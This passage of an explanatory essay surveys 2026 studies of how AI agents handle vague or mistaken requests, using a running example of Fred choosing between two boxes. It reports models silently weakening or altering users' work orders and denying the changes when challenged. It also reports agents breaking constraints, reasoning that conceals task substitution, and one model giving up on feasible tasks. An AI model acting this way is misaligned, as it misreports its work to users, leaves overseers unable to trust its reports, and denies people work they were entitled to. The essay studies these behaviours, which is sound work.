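Microsoft's rule would matter most if box B were locked and Fred had no right to open it. The model would then have to tell him that it couldn't get the diamond, even if it could easily pick the lock.

None of the three calls for full extrapolation. OpenAI wants a model to consider what the actual user might think after hearing a relevant fact, and then to tell the user the fact. Anthropic's "final goals" are the purposes behind a present request, like Fred's wish for a diamond. Concern for wellbeing goes further, because it includes someone's long-term interests as well as what they want today, but it still doesn't call for acting on the wishes of a much wiser person.

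Models don't always meet these aims. OpenAI admits that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports.

### Three ways to fail Fred

An AI can fail to notice that Fred's request won't get him the diamond, notice but say nothing, or correct the mistake without telling him.

| Failure | What happens to Fred | What the AI needed to do |
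|---|---|---|
| Not detecting the mismatch | He gets A, and the AI never considers why he wants it | Work out what the box is for |
| Complying silently | He gets A, although the AI knows it is empty | Tell him |
| Correcting silently | He gets B in a bag marked "A" | Tell him |

It's hard to tell from the result alone whether an AI missed the mistake or kept quiet about it, because Fred gets an empty box in both cases. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studies AI agents that research a question and write a report, and sorts their responses to vague questions into three groups. An agent can ask the user to clarify, state an assumption and proceed, or show no sign of recognising that anything was unclear. An agent that recognised the problem but didn't mention it would end up in the last group, along with agents that didn't notice it.

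Stating an assumption is often a good compromise. "I assumed you wanted the diamond, so this is box B" takes Fred a second to read, and he can still ask for A. Stating the assumption works less well when Fred can't undo the action.

### Do models ask when something is missing?

The best models of late 2026 often recognize requests that miss their aim, but most models that researchers have tested don't. *NFTBench* (November 2026) tests AI agents on tasks with NFTs, which are records of who owns an item, kept on a shared digital ledger. The agent can complete some tasks as asked, but others are impossible, and a few require it to ask for clarification. NFT transactions can be hard to reverse, which makes a wrong guess expensive.

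Ten of the 15 models solved at most three of the ten artificial tasks that called for clarification, though twelve of the 15 solved more than 70% of the artificial tasks that were possible as asked. GPT-6 Luna solved 35 of 42 possible tasks and 23 of 27 impossible ones, but only 3 of the 10 that called for clarification. It was much better at recognising impossible tasks than at recognising when it needed more information.

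*NFTBench* adds three clarification tasks based on real code, bringing the total to 13. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 11 of these and a DeepSeek model on 6. With so few tasks, two equally good models would differ by this much about one time in ten. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the highest overall score, failed only 3 of the 79 artificial tasks, so it must have solved at least 7 of the 10 that called for clarification.

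The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved five of those ten, more than GPT-6 Luna. But it also gave up on half of the artificial tasks it could have completed, compared with 10% for GPT-6 Luna. Some of its success may come from a general tendency to give up, which would look like good judgment if the test contained only unclear requests.

Agents also often ask about the wrong thing. In *PersonaCUABench* (October 2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users who phrase the same task in their own ways and leave some requirements unsaid. Most of the omissions occur in information-finding tasks, where GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%.

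The models asked 609 questions in total. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the repeated questions may have been reasonable requests for confirmation, since users sometimes asked to review an action before the agent took it. Even so, an agent that weighed the value of each question, as the REVOIR assistant tries to do, would presumably have asked far fewer of them.

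GPT-6 Astra does better when someone tells it when to ask. *MultiVerse*, a test from November 2026, adds instructions to tasks that a model could otherwise solve, including instructions about whether to ask for clarification or go ahead without it. GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of these clarification instructions, the lowest rate of any model tested. Following such instructions is a different skill from recognising an unclear request unaided. The result suggests that users who want to be consulted should say so at the start.

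### Asking someone who is wrong

A clarifying question doesn't help much if the person's answer rests on the same mistake as their request. One agent in *PersonaCUABench* asked four simulated users which year they meant. All four answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and the agent failed each time.

This is like asking Fred whether he is sure about box A. The agent needed to tell the users what they didn't know, that the site had figures only for 2024, and then ask whether those would do.

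The wider results of the test are also discouraging. On information tasks, agents that asked about an omitted requirement then met it in 10 of 33 cases. When agents received the original request instead, they met the same requirements 61% of the time. Agents did better on tasks that required an action, meeting the requirement in 14 of 20 cases after asking. Within the same task, cases where the agent asked a question went better than cases where it didn't for four models and worse for five.

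This doesn't show that asking does harm, because agents ask more often on tasks they already find difficult. On information tasks, they asked in 7.5% of cases where the original request also led to failure and in 2.9% of cases where it didn't.

GPT-6 Luna's results on the impossible tasks in *NFTBench* are more hopeful. People who ask for the impossible often have a false belief about what is possible, and the model handled 80 of the 90 tasks correctly. But an impossible task usually exposes the mistake when the agent tries it and fails, whereas nothing stops a helper from handing Fred an empty box. *BASIS* is closer to Fred's case because its users make requests that can be carried out despite the mistake, such as restarting a printer that has run out of paper.

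### Finishing the job in the wrong way

An agent that can't proceed has an obvious reason to ask. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this situation with one where the agent can finish the job but may break a rule on the way.

They started with 48 computing tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or writing a report from sales records. For each task, they wrote a complete set of instructions and six worse versions. Each worse version made one kind of information vague or left it out:

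- the goal, such as asking for "a suitable summary" of a file instead of the number of lines in it;
- the context, such as which of several sales records to trust;
- the constraints, such as which files the agent must not open.

The researchers also made cheating possible by giving the agents some tools that could reach protected information. Five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4) each ran in four harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that supplies it with information and lets it use tools. The researchers ran every test three times, for a total of 20,160 runs, and reported them in October 2026.

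When the goal was unclear, agents completed the task 57.2 percentage points less often than with full instructions, partly because some stopped to ask. When the constraints were unclear, agents still mostly finished the task, with completion down only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Unclear context mainly made agents use more computing, perhaps because they were comparing possible sources.

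Would more questions have helped? Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have been worth. Let $C$ be 1 if an agent asked for clarification in a run and 0 if it didn't, $J$ be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $F$ be the same agent's average success on that task with full instructions. The estimated gain from answering is

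$$g=\mathbb{E}[\,C\,(F-J)\,]$$

Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of runs when it has full instructions. In 100 runs with an unclear goal, it asks for clarification in 40 and fails all 40 because it gets no answer. Answering its questions would produce about 28 more successes. If it asks in only 5 of 100 runs with unclear constraints, and fails those for the same reason, answering would produce only 3 or 4 more successes, no matter how often it breaks the rules in the other 95.

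The actual estimates followed this pattern. Answering the agents' questions could have rescued a good deal of unfinished work but would not have prevented most of the constraint violations. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses (the software around the model) than between models. A developer who wants an agent to consult people therefore has to look at the harness as well as the model.

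The formula assumes that an answer restores all the missing information, but users who named the wrong year didn't restore it. The figure of 73 points also needs some care, because half of the versions with unclear constraints left a rule out altogether and the agents still lost marks for breaking it. People often assume that others will leave private files alone without being asked, much as you assume that a rescuer will not blow up the building. Blaming an agent for opening a file when nobody has told it not to may therefore be less harsh than it seems. An agent that serves what people want has to recognise some unstated rules, and ask when it isn't sure.

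### Noticing and saying nothing

Researchers can ask a silent model directly whether it has recognised a problem. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) told models to adopt two opposing personas without saying which took priority, a little like telling Fred's helper to be both as frank and as reassuring as possible. The models acknowledged the conflict when asked, but often didn't mention it while doing the task. They frequently favoured one persona, and even their apparent compromises could lean towards one side.

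These models clearly could recognise the conflict when asked about it. It's less clear that they had recognised it while they worked, because being asked about a conflict is a strong hint that there is one. *Silent Arbitration* also tested only five small and medium-sized models, with eight pairs of personas, so it provides little evidence about the most capable models available when it appeared in November 2026. Its conflicts are also between two instructions, whereas Fred's request conflicts with his own aim.

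A user would want to know about either kind. If a model puts one instruction ahead of another without mentioning it, the person who gave them can't tell that there was a choice to make.

### Correcting without telling

The most capable models do not always follow instructions most closely. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 lawful, clear work orders from business users, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated, writing a staff policy or updating software. A model could do what the user asked or suggest changes, provided the suggestions were clearly separate from the draft. AlShikh counted how often a model weakened or altered the instructions without saying so.

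| Model (December 2026) | Silent overrides, out of 145 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 20 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 18 | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than the two Claude models | 109 of 1,885 | 5.8% |

The shares for the two Claude models rise to 46.3% and 35.8% among orders with complete results. The gap between the Claude models and the other models was largest in legal work, human resources, healthcare and finance. In legal work, the two Claude models altered 70.8% of orders without saying so, and the other models altered 19.9% without saying so.

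Suppose Nora has agreed to let a concert hall pay her 90 days after each performance, in return for a higher fee. She asks a model to write the 90-day term into a contract, and it writes 30 days because that is usually better for musicians. The model may be right about that, but it doesn't know about the higher fee, and if Nora doesn't reread the clause, she will send the hall terms the hall never accepted. If the model had written 90 days and added a note about the usual terms, she could have ignored the note.

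Anthropic's constitution describes this behavior, handing over a weaker version while pretending otherwise, as a failure. It may still be a side effect of training models to consider people's final goals and wellbeing. A model would behave much like this if it had learned to look beyond the literal request but not to say when it had done so.

AlShikh also challenged the Claude models about 65 of their overrides, over four turns of conversation. The model explicitly admitted substituting its own judgment in 75.4% of these cases, and deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats in 20.0%. The admissions are weak evidence about why the model made the change, since chatbots tend to agree with users, as Sharma and colleagues found in conversations where users' beliefs were at risk. The drafts are better evidence because anyone can compare them with the orders.

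Each model received each order once, so the results don't show whether it would make the same change every time. The orders also came from fields where a cautious writer might want to add a qualification, so the rates don't measure how often these models alter a request for something like a recipe.

A model's written reasoning can help to explain an override, but it can mislead too. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how models reasoned when they had to stay faithful to a source document that opposed what they would otherwise say, and blames their lapses on the training meant to make models well behaved. Three older models differed in how they went wrong:

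- A Claude model mostly argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. This happened in 65.1% of its reasoning overall and in 96.7% on social and safety topics.
- When GPT-4o failed, it mostly discussed the structure of the document and never mentioned that it was departing from it.
- DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3% of cases.

Someone who read only the Claude model's reasoning would see a responsible concern about misinformation, and would need the original instruction to realise that the model had replaced the task. Similarly, if a helper wrote a thoughtful page on why people shouldn't own diamonds and then gave Fred a book, someone who read only that page would need to see Fred's request to notice the substitution. Another language model sorted the reasoning into these types, so the exact percentages depend on its judgment.

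### What someone wanted last time

An AI that remembers earlier conversations may need to ask fewer questions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a section of OpenAI's new Model Spec explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want. In Mowshowitz's summary, a model should use what it knows about someone, but it shouldn't generalise too far from it, override the details of the present request or reveal private information.

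The rule against overriding details helps Fred. Suppose he has asked for a diamond on each of his last nine visits. When he asks for box A on the tenth, the AI has good reason to think he wants a diamond again, and can mention that there's one in B. But it can't learn from those visits whether A is his mother's sewing box, since he hadn't seen the box before. If the AI used his history to replace his request, it would be most confident that he wanted a diamond on the day he wanted something new.

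Memory also makes a silent correction harder to detect. A stranger who brings Fred the wrong box has probably made a mistake, but an assistant that knows his habits can always say that the box is what he usually likes. A test of whether an AI uses a person's history well would need to include requests that depart from that history as well as requests that follow it.

### Who decides what the right answer was?

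These tests use different standards. Huang and colleagues wrote complete instructions and then removed parts, so they scored agents on a purpose the agents couldn't fully see. AlShikh scored models on the words of the order. A helper who quietly gives Fred box B would do well by the first standard and badly by the second. A helper who says "The diamond is in B. Which box would you like?" would be acceptable under both, though under the first, the task would be unfinished until Fred replied.

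To score either kind of test, researchers must know the answer in advance, so agents only have to recover a purpose that someone has already written down. A simulated user with a list of requirements doesn't change their mind after a conversation or discover that two of their aims conflict. In the notation for Fred, the tests measure whether an AI can estimate $U_F$ and notice where his beliefs $p_F$ are wrong, but not whether it can predict $U_{F'}$, what he would value after thinking it over.

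Researchers could test short extrapolations on real people. Bartling and colleagues already have data on what online workers chose when they were wrong about the odds and what they chose when they knew the correct odds. An AI could see the mistaken choice, predict the informed one, and then decide whether to inform the worker, overrule them or do nothing. This would measure how well the AI predicts separately from what it does with the prediction. Most current tests combine the two in a single score.

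A test based on the angry email would take slightly longer. People could write to someone who had annoyed them, have an AI predict whether they would still want to send the message the next morning, and then decide for themselves when morning came. Researchers could check the prediction against a real decision by a slightly wiser version of the same person, rather than an answer they had written themselves.
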